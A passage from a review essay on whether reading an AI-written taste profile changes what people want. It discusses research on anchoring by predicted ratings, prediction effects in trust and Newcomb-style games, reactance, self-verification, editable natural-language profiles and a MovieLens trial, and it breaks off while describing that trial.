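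A profile written in sentences usually gives Marta no number to adjust from, so selective recall is the more likely route. The line about quiet films might remind her of three that she loved and not of the two she abandoned halfway, and she would then judge tonight's drama by the three. This is similar to Bem's self-perception theory, since in both cases people consult their own past. But Bem's observers reach a conclusion about themselves, while Marta has only reached one about a film. If she searched her memory in this way every evening, she might eventually form a new self-image as well, so anchoring could lead to identity uptake. (People sometimes even give reasons for choices they never made, in experiments on choice blindness.)

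Most anchoring experiments use factual questions, where researchers can measure the error against the right answer. Film ratings have no right answer, so researchers on recommender systems had to test separately whether anchors affect tastes.

### Predicted ratings

In the 2003 paper *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked people to rate films they had already rated. People who saw no prediction mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When the screen showed a "predicted" rating one point above or below a person's original one, the new ratings tended to move in the same direction. But the participants were recalling films they had seen some time before, so the displayed rating may have filled a gap in their memories.

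Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues avoided this problem by having people rate something they had just seen. They reported three experiments, first in the workshop volume *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, eds., 2011) and then in the journal article *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013).

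In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it out of five stars. Before watching, some read that a recommender system had predicted they would give it 1.5 stars, and others read that it had predicted 4.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. The average rating was 3.48 stars among people who saw the high number, 3.22 among those who saw no prediction, and 2.78 among those who saw the low number. The 0.70-star gap between the high and low groups is about 0.7 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a medium-to-large effect.

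The second experiment used a real recommender. Each of 197 people watched a programme they had not seen before, and saw either the system's actual prediction of their rating, a prediction 1.5 stars higher, one 1.5 stars lower, or none. People shown the higher prediction rated programmes 0.40 stars above the actual prediction, and people shown the lower one rated them 0.12 stars below it. Showing the actual prediction made no measurable difference, since people who saw it rated programmes 0.13 stars above it and people who saw no prediction rated them 0.14 stars above it.

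In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, many of which appeared next to a prediction that the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 1.5 points. On average, ratings moved by 0.35 points for each point of alteration, compared with about 0.23 in the first experiment and 0.17 in the second. People therefore moved, on average, about a sixth to a third of the way towards the altered prediction. The correlation between the alteration and the rating varied from −0.27 to 0.87 across people, so some followed the predictions closely and others ignored them or perhaps went against them.

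These substantial effects on ratings may not reflect changes in enjoyment. Some participants in the first experiment saw the prediction only after the episode had ended, and it affected their ratings about as much (3.43 stars against 2.88). It couldn't have changed how funny they found the episode while watching. According to Felfernig and colleagues' volume, the researchers concluded that the anchor probably acts when people are working out their answer. With only about thirty people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest additional effect of seeing the prediction first.

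The researchers describe the change in two ways that are hard to reconcile. The 2013 article by Adomavicius and colleagues treats the prediction as an anchor for a preference that people construct when asked. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*, from the same line of research, treats the shifted rating as a distorted report that contaminates the system's data. If Marta has no settled opinion of an episode until someone asks, there is no undistorted rating to recover, whereas if she already has an opinion, the anchor has changed only what she tells the service. Her later choices might show which description is right, but the three experiments measured only ratings.

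Either way, the shifted ratings make the service's predictions look more accurate than they were.

The credibility of the prediction may also matter. In the first experiment, some people read that the system was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. Among them, the gap between the high and low groups fell to 0.25 stars, which was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that anchoring in this setting is more than a reaction to numbers. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because chance could easily account for the change. The gap shrank by 0.45 stars, and a separate calculation from the published figures gives a standard error of about 0.35 for that change.

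Later work suggests that numbers are nonetheless part of the explanation. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that graphical displays of a predicted rating biased people's ratings less than numerical ones did, although no display removed the bias. They conclude that an anchor works partly because it is on the same scale as the answer. "You prefer quiet, serious films" is not on a five-star scale, so it may pull ratings less than "You would give this 4.5 stars." But a predicted rating covers only one programme, while a sentence in a profile could come to mind whenever Marta watches a quiet film.

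### Predictions about repaying a stranger

Changing a rating costs nothing. Bauer and Gill tested whether a prediction could change how people treat a stranger when money is at stake.

The study used a standard investment game. An investor starts with 10 units and either keeps them or hands them all to a borrower. If the investor hands them over, the researchers triple the amount, and the borrower can return anything from nothing to all 30 units. Investors gain only if borrowers return more than 10. All 566 participants in the main experiment were borrowers, and each unit was worth ten cents. The investors were 25 people from an earlier pilot study.

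The borrowers first answered questions about themselves without knowing why. A machine-learning model then used twelve of their traits to predict whether they would return more than 10 units. The model had been trained on 1,048 observations from an earlier study of students and was right 63% of the time in tests.

The experiment had five conditions. In the baseline, borrowers heard nothing about predictions. In the other four, they learned that either the model or a group of human experts had made a prediction about them, and that the investor either had or had not seen it before deciding. Borrowers also guessed how much the investor expected back, and earned a bonus if they were close. In the baseline, they returned 12.15 units on average and thought the investor expected 12.56. A favourable prediction is that the borrower will return more than 10 units. The averages in the other four conditions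 were as follows.

| Source of prediction | Did the investor see it? | Returned: favourable | Returned: unfavourable | Thought investor expected: favourable | Thought investor expected: unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 | 13.76 | 5.79 |
| Model | No | 13.22 | 10.45 | 13.96 | 9.14 |
| Human experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 | 13.77 | 6.37 |
| Human experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 | 14.44 | 10.27 |

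When the investor had seen the model's prediction, borrowers returned 11% more than the baseline if the prediction was favourable and 25% less (about thirty cents) if it was unfavourable.

One explanation for this is that the borrower inferred from the prediction what the investor hoped to get back. The private condition removes that explanation, because the investor decided without seeing the prediction. Any effect that remains must come from the borrower's own knowledge of it. Most of the favourable effect remained, and so did a little over half of the unfavourable one. But neither private effect was significant at the usual 5% level in the main analysis, where both p-values were between 0.05 and 0.10.

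Bauer and Gill attribute the private effect to anchoring. Both predictions referred to the number 10, so a purely numerical anchor would have pulled repayments down from 12.15 in both cases, but the favourable prediction raised them. If borrowers did anchor, they anchored on what the prediction meant, and a sentence in a profile would also have to anchor people through its meaning.

### Beliefs about what others expect

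In economics, a second-order belief is a belief about what someone else believes or expects. Such beliefs affect behaviour because people tend to feel guilty when they disappoint others. Bauer and Gill think the predictions changed repayments mainly by changing what borrowers thought the investor expected.

The figures partly support them. Borrowers who privately learned of an unfavourable prediction thought the investor expected 9.14 units, well below the baseline, even though the investor didn't know about the prediction. When the investor had seen the prediction and invested anyway, borrowers' estimate dropped to 5.79. They seem to have conveniently concluded that the investor didn't expect much, when they could have concluded that the investor trusted them and deserved a good return. Psychologists and economists call this use of ambiguity as an excuse "moral wiggle room".

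Once Bauer and Gill adjusted for these beliefs statistically, the effect of the predictions on repayments nearly disappeared. But borrowers stated their beliefs after deciding how much to return. Someone who had decided to keep most of the money had a reason to say the investor expected little, though the bonus for accurate guesses would have discouraged false answers.

The human-expert condition is a larger problem for the expectation view. When investors had ignored an unfavourable prediction from experts, borrowers thought the investors expected only 6.37 units back, almost as little as in the matching condition with the model. But these borrowers returned 12.03 units, about the same as the baseline, so believing that investors expected little was not enough to make borrowers return less.

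Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers saw it as kinder for an investor to ignore an expert than to ignore an algorithm. Borrowers believed that investors rated the experts as about 73% accurate and the algorithm as about 64% accurate, so giving someone a chance against expert advice seemed to show more trust. In fact, investors had rated the two almost equally.

If Marta reads her profile alone on a settings page, there is no investor, so the private condition is the better comparison. Unfavourable predictions had weaker effects in that condition. Expectations could matter more when someone posts a list of their interests to an Instagram Story. A chat assistant that remarks on someone's dislike of cramped seating may also seem to expect them to behave accordingly, although it has no feelings they could hurt. The game did not test how far people try to live up to a machine's apparent expectations,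 because a real person always stood to lose money.

### An anchor, a label or an obvious cue

The private effect could also arise because borrowers adopted the prediction as part of their identity. In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall (Additional data collection)*, the 2022 registration of a second round of data collection, Bauer describes the prediction as an assessment of whether the borrower is a selfish person. Borrowers who read the prediction that way received a label much like "charitable" or "uncharitable" in Kraut's study of donors.

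Bauer and Gill doubt this explanation. If borrowers had been learning what sort of people they were, those who trusted the prediction more should have changed their beliefs more, but they did not. Perceived accuracy did not have the expected effect either, which counts against the idea that borrowers were deferring to an authority. Bauer and Gill could not rule out that some people like to prove predictions right.

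The design gives another reason to doubt that borrowers adopted the prediction as part of their identity. They decided how much to return without knowing what had been predicted about them. Each stated an amount for a favourable prediction and an amount for an unfavourable one, and the actual prediction determined which amount counted. Few people could switch from seeing themselves as generous to seeing themselves as selfish between the two answers.

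This method let the researchers observe responses to right and wrong predictions without deceiving anyone, but it is also the study's main limitation. People who answer the same question twice with one detail changed may assume that the detail should matter, and change their answer for that reason. Also, unlike readers of a profile, the participants made their decisions without first reading a real assessment of themselves.

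The predictions changed how much borrowers returned mainly when the predictions were wrong. Bauer and Gill used a survey question to classify borrowers as naturally inclined to reciprocate or not. When the investor had seen the model's prediction, reciprocators predicted to be selfish returned 31% less than similar people in the baseline, and non-reciprocators predicted to reciprocate returned 32% more. Correct predictions had no significant effect.

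In the studies of labels, by contrast, people accepted descriptions that suited them and ignored or resisted the rest. Anchoring explains this difference fairly well, since an anchor moves people most when it is far from where they would otherwise have ended up. However, there is some doubt about who was misclassified, because the survey question matched actual behaviour in only 63% of baseline cases.

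If tastes respond in the same way, inaccurate statements in a profile would change people more than accurate ones, at least when readers don't reject them. The second television experiment is consistent with this, because accurate predictions did not change ratings.

### Predictions that people cannot see

Just knowing that a prediction exists may sometimes be enough to influence people. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this in four studies with 1,305 people, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about rational choice.

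A participant sees two boxes and can take both or only Box B. Box A contains $1. An AI system has supposedly already predicted the choice, and Box B contains $3 if it predicted the participant would take only Box B, or nothing if it predicted they would take both. The participant doesn't learn the prediction before choosing, and nothing they do can change what is in Box B.

| Choice | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
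|---|---|---|
| Take only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $4 | $1 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays a dollar more. Someone who takes both for that reason alone is using what philosophers call causal reasoning, which is based only on what the choice can bring about. In evidential reasoning, the choice is a clue to what the AI predicted. Someone who trusts the AI may think, "If I take only Box B, the AI will have predicted that, and the box will be full."

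In the first study, with 200 people, 41% took only Box B when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided the contents. In the second, with 601 people, the figures were 42% to 45% with an AI and 15% with a random generator. Pooling the two studies, Naito and Shirado found that an AI prediction multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). That interval understates the uncertainty about the size of the effect, because the odds ratio calculated from the published percentages is about 2.0 in the first study and 4.3 in the second.

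The effect is clear, but the reason for it is less so. On evidential reasoning, giving up the sure dollar makes sense only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. Participants in the second study thought, on average, that it would be right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, Box B alone is worth 0.62 × $3, or $1.86, while both boxes are worth $1 + 0.38 × $3, or $2.14. Some participants will have trusted the AI more than average, but those who took one box did not rate its accuracy significantly higher than those who took both.

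Naito and Shirado conclude that people differ in how far they treat their own choices as evidence of what the AI predicted. Some participants' comments suggest that confusion is a simpler explanation. One person assumed the AI would see them as risk-averse, so they took only Box B to do the opposite of what it expected. But if the AI had expected caution, Box B would have been empty and they would have earned nothing.

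One part of the second study included something like a visible profile. Before choosing, some participants chatted for eight exchanges with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It asked about an expensive purchase, luck and regret, then described the participant's personality and said it knew what they would do next. Of these participants, 42% took only Box B, compared with 45% of those who had no chat, so the personal description did not strengthen the effect of the word "AI". But the chatbot had instructions not to reveal which choice it expected, so participants had no clear prediction to follow.

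The third study replaced the boxes with imaginary situations, including one about consumer habits. In it, a mobile phone company has already decided who will get a cheaper plan, based on a prediction of who uses little data. The customer is then offered 5 GB of free data. Accepting it can't affect the decision, but one participant wanted to act in line with the prediction for "a low-data user". That participant was acting like a low-data user in the hope of a discount, without necessarily seeing themselves any differently.

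Across three such situations, 27% of responses gave up the free benefit when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when human experts had, and 11% when nobody had. People were therefore ready to act on predictions from either source, and the human experts had somewhat more influence. The choices were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by refusing the data.

This research tested a situation quite different from reading a profile. Participants in the first three studies did not see the prediction before choosing, so they had no stated preference to anchor on or live up to. They also had a financial reason to care what the AI had predicted. The nearest equivalent would be Marta choosing a serious film because she thinks the service rewards people it has classed as serious viewers.

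Naito and Shirado interpret the effect as a change in how people reasoned, and do not claim that the AI changed anyone's preferences. Participants rarely explained their choice by saying they liked one option better, and presumably they all still preferred $4 to $3.

### Whether the predictions fulfilled themselves

In their fourth study, Naito and Shirado had 201 people play five rounds and told them the AI's prediction after each one. For about half, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B. For the rest, it always predicted that they would take both. Participants didn't know that the predictions were fixed.

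Among people whom the AI always expected to take both boxes, the share taking only Box B fell to 31% by the last round. In the other group, the share stayed about the same. Overall, the AI's predictions matched people's choices 50.7% of the time at the start and 59.2% at the end, although the AI had learned nothing. Naito and Shirado consider this consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

A more ordinary explanation is that people respond to the payoffs. When the AI always predicts "both boxes", Box B is always empty. People who take only Box B get nothing, see that they could have had a dollar, and have good reason to switch to taking both. The same would be true if Box B were empty for any other reason.

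The other group provides a better test, because there the payoffs did not favour doing what the AI predicted. Box B was always full, so taking it alone paid $3 and taking both paid $4. If people were drawn towards the prediction itself, more of them should have started taking only Box B, but they did not. The study can't show whether the prediction kept some people from switching to both boxes or whether they were content with $3.

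Naito and Shirado also point out that 31% is twice the 15% who took only Box B with a random generator in the second study. They read this as a sign that the AI's influence survived repeated failures. But people in the second study chose only once, and about half of those in the fourth began by taking only Box B, so the 31% may include many who were still learning.

A control group that played five rounds with Box B always empty and no mention of a prediction could have separated the effect of being described from the effect of exposure. Naito and Shirado left out a random-generator condition because a random device has no lasting expectation about anyone, and presenting it as if it did would have deceived participants. Without such a control group, the rise in accuracy is better evidence for the exposure route than for an effect of being described. The AI's prediction determined what was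 in the box, and people adapted to what they found in it. A profile controls the contents of a feed in the same way.

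## The view that people resist being described

Identity uptake and anchoring both predict that people will move towards their profile, so neither can explain why Marta might watch a car chase to prove hers wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of contrariness since the 1960s, and their work gives good reasons to expect it from people who can see their profiles. The profile singles out one person, comes from a company that profits from her choices, and affects everything the service later offers her.

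### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the theory of reactance in 1966. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues describe four stages in *Don't Tread on Me* (2026). People believe they are free to do something, an event threatens or removes that freedom, they feel a motive to restore it (the reactance itself), and they act on that motive. The direct way to restore the freedom is to do the discouraged thing, but people can also watch others do it or turn against whoever made the threat. The discouraged option often starts to look more attractive too.

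People feel reactance only over freedoms they know about and think they can use. They feel more of it when the threat is severe or when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) reports that Brehm found reactance stronger when a threat seemed personal, such as an order from a superior, than when it was impersonal, such as a shop running out of an ice cream flavour.

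A profile doesn't forbid anything, though, and an accurate one only describes what its reader already likes. Brehm thought that even an instruction matching someone's wishes could cause reactance. In his example, Mr Smith usually plays golf on Sundays and occasionally potters in his workshop. One Sunday Mrs Smith tells him he has to play golf because she needs him out of the house, and he now wants to be in the workshop.

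Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, tested this idea with 90 women students. Each marked on a 31-point scale how far she agreed that federal aid to church-run schools should stop. She then received a note, supposedly from another student, naming the side the two of them would defend in an essay, which was always the side she already favoured. A third of the students got a polite note that ended "if it's all right with you". The rest got an order, and half of them expected the same person to choose their side on four more essays.

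Students who got the polite note moved 1.37 points further towards their original side. Those who got a single order moved 0.27 points away from it, which was not significantly different. Those who expected more orders moved 4.17 points away, and 63% of them shifted in that direction, compared with 30% after the polite note.

A profile is like the series of orders in that a line about quiet films will affect many future evenings. But a profile with an edit button is closer to the polite note, which strengthened the students' existing views. The result may also be fragile, because Eyres (1974) used the same design in a master's thesis, and the main analysis did not support the movement away or the claim that it grows with the number of freedoms at stake.

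### Advice against a favourite

Fitzsimons and Lehmann studied how people respond to advice that contradicts their preferences. In the first three experiments, students compared four granola bars by taste and calories. Bar C tasted best and had fairly few calories, and earlier tests had shown that people found it attractive. The students then read a recommendation they had not asked for and chose a bar. A fourth experiment used cars, with advice from a motoring magazine. The table gives the share who chose the attractive option.

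| Group | Adviser recommended it | Adviser recommended against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bars, advice from a shopper at a taste test | 60% | 59% |
| Bars, advice from a health magazine | 71% | 93% |
| Bars, magazine, students might receive the bar they chose | 65% | 95% |
| Bars, magazine, students might receive a random bar | 75% | 44% |
| Bars, magazine, students prone to reactance | 53% | 79% |
| Bars, magazine, students less prone to it | 63% | 36% |
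| Cars, magazine, students prone to reactance | 47% | 92% |
| Cars, magazine, students less prone to it | 53% | 52% |

The students ignored the shopper but went against the magazine's advice. If they had simply thought the magazine was wrong, they should have ignored it too. They also went against it only when their choice could affect which bar they got, and tended to follow it when chance would decide. Both findings fit Brehm's theory, in which people resist when pressure has some force and threatens a freedom they have.

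Everyone in these experiments read a recommendation before choosing, so it is uncertain how strongly the advice pushed people away from what it recommended. The nearest baseline is the shopper's advice, at about 60%. Fitzsimons and Lehmann also didn't ask the students which bar they preferred before giving the advice, and assumed it was bar C.

The closest equivalent in a profile is a false statement that the person dislikes something. Someone who loves lentils might eat more of them after reading that they don't like them. But the reaction would probably be weaker, because the magazine gave students instructions and a profile only describes a person.

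### Descriptions that set terms

*When Identity Marketing Backfires* (Bhattacharjee, Berger and Menon, 2014) is more relevant to profiles because it is about messages that describe who people are. The researchers compared messages that mention an identity with messages that define what someone must do to have it. In one experiment, 243 people saw an advertisement for an environmentally friendly soap and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to buy it. Some had first written about themselves as a friend to the environment.

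Among those people, the slogan "A good choice for consumers" averaged 3.45. "A good choice for green consumers" averaged 4.36, but the defining slogan, "The only good choice for green consumers!", averaged only 2.74. The slogans made no measurable difference to people who had written about being a friend to their peers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the defining slogan made green consumers feel less able to express who they were, which statistically accounted for part of their reluctance to buy. But when 59 marketing executives chose between the slogans, the defining one was the most popular.

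Most lines in current profiles only mention a taste, so on this evidence they should attract more than they repel. The risk increases when a service draws conclusions for the reader, such as by telling Marta that a serious viewer like her belongs at tonight's premiere. The risk may also be greater among regular users, since Zemack-Rugar, Moore and Fitzsimons (2017) found that a brand's committed customers showed more reactance to assertive advertisements than uncommitted ones did.

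People may also object to being categorised at all. Esade's *Calculators for women?* describes research on "categorization threat", in which people avoid a product because its marketing seems to push them into a type of consumer. But according to the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, the same research found that Black women were more willing to buy a shampoo labelled as sulfate-free for Black women, because the label reflected a real need. Mentioning a traveller's need for air conditioning may therefore offend them less than telling them what type of traveller they are.

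The average effect of wording is modest. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, a meta-analysis published in 2026, combined 33 studies and found a correlation of 0.20 between freedom-threatening language and reactance, or about 4% of the variation between people. Sensenig and Brehm themselves thought that reactance usually weakens persuasion without reversing it. If so, reactance would most often make a profile less persuasive, and few readers would go as far as Marta did in the car chase example.

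### Self-verification

People can also reject a profile because it doesn't match how they see themselves. In the early 1980s the psychologist William Swann proposed that people want others to see them as they see themselves, since a stable self-view helps them predict how others will treat them. He called this self-verification, and the idea extends to unflattering self-views. In later experiments, he and his colleagues found that people with a low opinion of themselves often preferred to spend time with someone who had judged them unfavourably.

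Reactance and self-verification predict different things because reactance depends on whether people feel their freedom is threatened, while self-verification depends on whether a description matches how they see themselves. If a service tells Marta that she gives up on long films, and she knows that she does, self-verification predicts that she will accept the description. Reactance could still make her sit through a four-hour film out of defiance. If the service calls her a horror fan and she can't stand horror, self-verification predicts that she will reject the description and keep watching what she watched before. Her preference doesn't change, because she never doubted it and has no lost freedom to restore.

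In the study by García-Arch and colleagues, people's self-ratings moved slightly away from feedback that conflicted with them, so rejecting feedback may sometimes change how people rate themselves.

A 1982 experiment by Swann and Craig Hill suggests that the chance to object also matters. Students who saw themselves as dominant were told they seemed submissive, or the reverse. Those who could respond to the person who described them resisted the description and hardly changed their self-ratings, while those who couldn't respond changed theirs more. If the same is true of profiles, correcting a line could help readers hold on to their own view of themselves, apart from any effect on the recommendations.

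### Misleading the system

Some people try to change what a system believes about them. *How to Trick AI* (Völkel, Häuslschmid and colleagues, 2020) asked 21 people to do this. Each person chatted with a customer-service chatbot, then read the personality profile it had produced from their writing. They then repeated the conversation while trying to disguise their personality, with a €50 prize for the largest mismatch between the two profiles.

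The participants suggested 41 cues and strategies. Twelve participants varied the length of their messages, and six wrote the opposite of what they would normally say. On average, the score for each of the five personality traits changed by 7.6 to 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. But no comparison group chatted twice without trying to deceive, so some of this change may be ordinary variation. The first profiles also did not correlate significantly with a standard personality questionnaire, so participants may have been disguising traits the chatbot had never detected.

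This shows what people can do for a prize, but it is weak evidence of what they would do unprompted. Eleven participants said they would use such tricks at work or in job interviews, but only two mentioned social media, and ten said the tricks were too exhausting for everyday life. One would not deceive Amazon's assistant Alexa because "I need something from her". People who rely on a profile for good recommendations have the same reason to leave it accurate.

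Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026), in *The Neighborhood*, observed reactions to real AI-written profiles. Their 262 participants spent at least five minutes on a simulated social network, and could then have OpenAI's GPT-4o infer their age, gender, region and personality from their activity there. Forty-four did not have a report made, most or all of them by choice. Some who read their report were impressed and others were "freaked out". Some had expected mistakes because they had put false details in their profiles, though they did so before learning that an AI would describe them. Afterwards, 56.7% expected to think more carefully about what they did online. Yu and colleagues did not check whether participants actually did so, and the reports covered personal attributes more than tastes.

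Resistance to personalisation is easier to find in ordinary use. In interviews for *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), nine participants said they deliberately manipulated what they engaged with to "train" a recommender, and four avoided interacting to leave no traces. Some also wanted more variety, such as a feed that was "3/4 familiar, 1/4 different". Both tactics depend on users' own theories of how the system works. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) points out that people who use them assume the platform will treat their behaviour as feedback.

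*Users' Activity Logs* (2026) examines people's views of the records Google keeps on them. One participant complained that after a single search "everything starts showing up" about the same topic. Another said of targeted ads, "if I want something, I will go and search for it myself." But a third described coming to want a product they didn't need after seeing it advertised so often. These people were reacting to what the systems showed them, and few had read a description of themselves. Their complaints are therefore evidence that people feel pigeonholed by the content they are shown. A written profile might make that feeling worse, or it might relieve it by explaining why they see that content.

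### Three kinds of rejection

Marta might reject the text without changing what she watches. She might delete the line, as some users of the film site MovieLens did with theirs, or decide it is nonsense and forget it. Self-verification theory predicts this outcome when a profile is wrong.

She might act against the description only for show. She plays the car chase so that the service, or a friend who has seen her profile, will stop treating her as predictable, but she would still choose the quiet drama if nobody were keeping a record. Völkel and colleagues' participants put on this kind of show when asked to. Even an act can have lasting effects, because the service records the car chase and recommends more of them, and she may come to like some. According to Bem's theory of self-perception, she might also forget why she watched them and conclude that she must like them.

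Or car chases might come to appeal to her more than they used to, even when she is alone and nobody is recording. Only this outcome is a change in preference. Brehm's theory allows for it, since a threatened option is supposed to become more attractive, but there is little evidence for it. Sensenig and Brehm asked students for their "actual feelings", but only moments after an irritating note. In Fitzsimons and Lehmann's second experiment, students who had a real choice and read advice against bar C rated their confidence in their decision at 9.5 out of 10, compared with 7.3 in the other groups. They may have liked the bar more, or they may have been resisting the advice.

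The theory doesn't establish which of these things people are doing. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) notes that attempts to measure reactance directly have mostly captured anger and counterarguments, and that the motive behind it is still largely assumed. A reader can be angry at a profile and dispute all of it without any change in what they want.

### When the average is zero

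In most of the experiments on labels and predicted ratings, groups who read a description moved towards it on average or didn't move. If people resisted being described, one might expect these groups to have moved away from it. But an average can hide people who moved away if others moved towards the description.

This happened in Fitzsimons and Lehmann's third experiment. The published percentages imply that 58% of students chose bar C whether the magazine recommended it or advised against it. Yet advice against the bar raised that share by 26 points among students prone to reactance and lowered it by 27 points among the rest. Anyone who looked only at the totals would have concluded that the students ignored the magazine.

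One weakness of the split by personality is that the students filled in the reactance questionnaire after making their choice, and Rosenberg and colleagues report doubts about whether such questionnaires measure a stable trait or just negative feeling. The second experiment is more convincing because the researchers decided at random who would have a real choice. The totals were again close, at about 70% and 66%, because large movements in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

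Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar pattern among 162 parents. Some parents first recalled times when they felt certain and others recalled times when they felt uncertain, which affected how sure they felt of themselves as parents. All then saw an advertisement that called a sunscreen either great for parents or the only one for a responsible parent. Among the more certain parents, the second, more demanding message lowered the likelihood of buying from 4.40 to 3.50 on a seven-point scale. Among the less certain, it raised the likelihood from 3.73 to 4.44. Overall, the two messages did about equally well.

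An average change of zero isn't evidence of hidden reactance by itself, because a profile that did nothing would produce the same result. Researchers can test for hidden reactance by predicting beforehand who will move in which direction, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did. Unusually varied responses are another clue. In Sensenig and Brehm's study, attitude changes were nearly three times as spread out among students expecting further orders as among those who got the polite note.

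The parents' results also suggest who is likely to resist. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which a controlling message produced the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand, while people who felt uncertain reacted no worse to it than to a supportive one. If readers of profiles are similar, people who are still working out what they like will resist a confident description less than people with settled tastes, and so will be less protected from its influence.

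## The view that a profile helps people work out what they want

A profile could most help people who are still working out what they like, though they may also be the easiest to influence. Many preferences stay vague until someone puts them into words, which most people find hard to do from scratch. If a friend asks Marta what films she likes, she might say "dramas, mostly". If she reads "You prefer quiet, serious films", she might object that "quiet" is right but "serious" isn't, because she enjoys dry humour. Correcting the sentence teaches her something about her taste that she would not have learned if the service had hidden its guess.

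People who hold this view expect reading a profile to change the reader somewhat. In Marta's case, they count the change as progress as long as she ends up with a description that fits her better than "dramas, mostly" did.

### Profiles that people can read and correct

In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) argue that a recommender should describe each user's tastes in a passage of ordinary language, short and clear enough for the user to check and edit, and should base its recommendations on that passage alone. Users could then see everything the system had concluded about them and change their recommendations by editing the passage.

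In the paper's worked example, an imaginary user has rated nine films. The first draft of the profile says they like films about prison and dislike romantic comedies. The user edits it to say they do like refined romantic comedies, can't stand films about drunken behaviour, and accept violence if the cinematography is great. The system could hardly have worked that out from nine ratings. It then recommends films such as *Roman Holiday* instead of films such as *The Waterboy*.

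Radlinski and colleagues think editing would also let people delete a passing interest, say that their tastes have changed, or state an aspiration. For example, someone who has watched only thrillers for a year may want to start watching documentaries, which their viewing history could not show.

Radlinski and colleagues also recognise that people struggle to describe their own tastes. A film critic can do it fluently, but many users get no further than "I like sci-fi". The researchers therefore suggest letting people choose and edit ready-made phrases. This is easier, but the system decides which phrases are available. They write that a profile should ideally match what users would say about themselves or would agree with if they saw it. These standards differ. Marta might agree with "quiet, serious films", "character-driven stories" or "slow, beautiful cinema" without having thought of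 any of them herself. Her agreement with one description shows that she finds it acceptable, but she might have accepted several others.

The paper was a proposal, and its small feasibility study involved no users. Radlinski and colleagues mention some discouraging evidence, including that people who edited their profiles in early systems for filtering documents did not get better results. They suspect this was because those profiles consisted of keywords.

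According to *SteerEval* (2026), most studies have found that recommenders using written profiles are about as accurate as existing systems, and sometimes more accurate. But *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendation in which profiles that users found more representative led to only slightly better recommendations. How well users feel a profile describes them is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is.

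### Helping people who don't know what to ask for

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that AI assistants should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. Their example is a novice buying hiking boots. The novice can give a size, a price and a colour, but has never heard of lug depth, which affects the terrain a boot can handle safely. Someone has to explain lug depth before it is useful to ask the novice which depth they prefer.

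Saracay and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature. People can state a preference about a search feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. For an experience feature, they need to see examples first. For a credence feature, such as the difference between two similar fabrics, they need an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten of its features. Participants who were unsure could ask for examples or an explanation, and all of them did at least once. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. This suggests that many people need help before they can answer. But the researchers counted any written answer as a preference, so some participants may simply have picked one of the examples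 they had just seen.

The main part of the paper is CoShop, a test in which AI models help simulated shoppers choose clothes, films or books. Each shopper begins with a few preferences and gains more when the model asks, shows or explains the right thing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start. When it had to draw them out in conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested got above 56% in conversation for any kind of product. The models asked many questions but almost never explained anything.

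These results are weaker evidence about forming preferences than they seem, because each simulated shopper has a hidden target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. Every preference the shopper can "construct" is a feature of that item, so the model can only uncover existing preferences, not change what the shopper wants. *AcCoRD* (2026), a later test, adds preferences for unusual options that shoppers probably wouldn't think of, but it also fixes these in advance. A real person has no hidden target, so nobody can check whether the assistant helped them find a preference they already had or gave them a new one.

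CoShop also suggests that a profile may be the wrong kind of help, since it would only describe the novice, who needs to learn about boots. When Saracay and colleagues gave two of the models the shopper's past ratings, accuracy was, if anything, lower. Giving shoppers complete descriptions of the items helped more, raising the share of correct choices from 36% to 46% with GPT-4.1 mini.

### The MovieLens trial

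The closest thing to a field test of this view took place on MovieLens, a site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. *Co-Authoring the Self* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) began with a survey of the site's active users in October 2024. Many of the 266 people who completed it asked for short AI-written explanations of their tastes, so there was demand for a visible profile.

The trial ran for eight weeks, from 29 March to 24 May 2025. The site had 1,775 active users during the trial, and each could open a page called "Your Interest Summary". A pop-up message announced the page, and using it was voluntary. It had three editable boxes for the user's recent likes, long-term interests and long-term dislikes.

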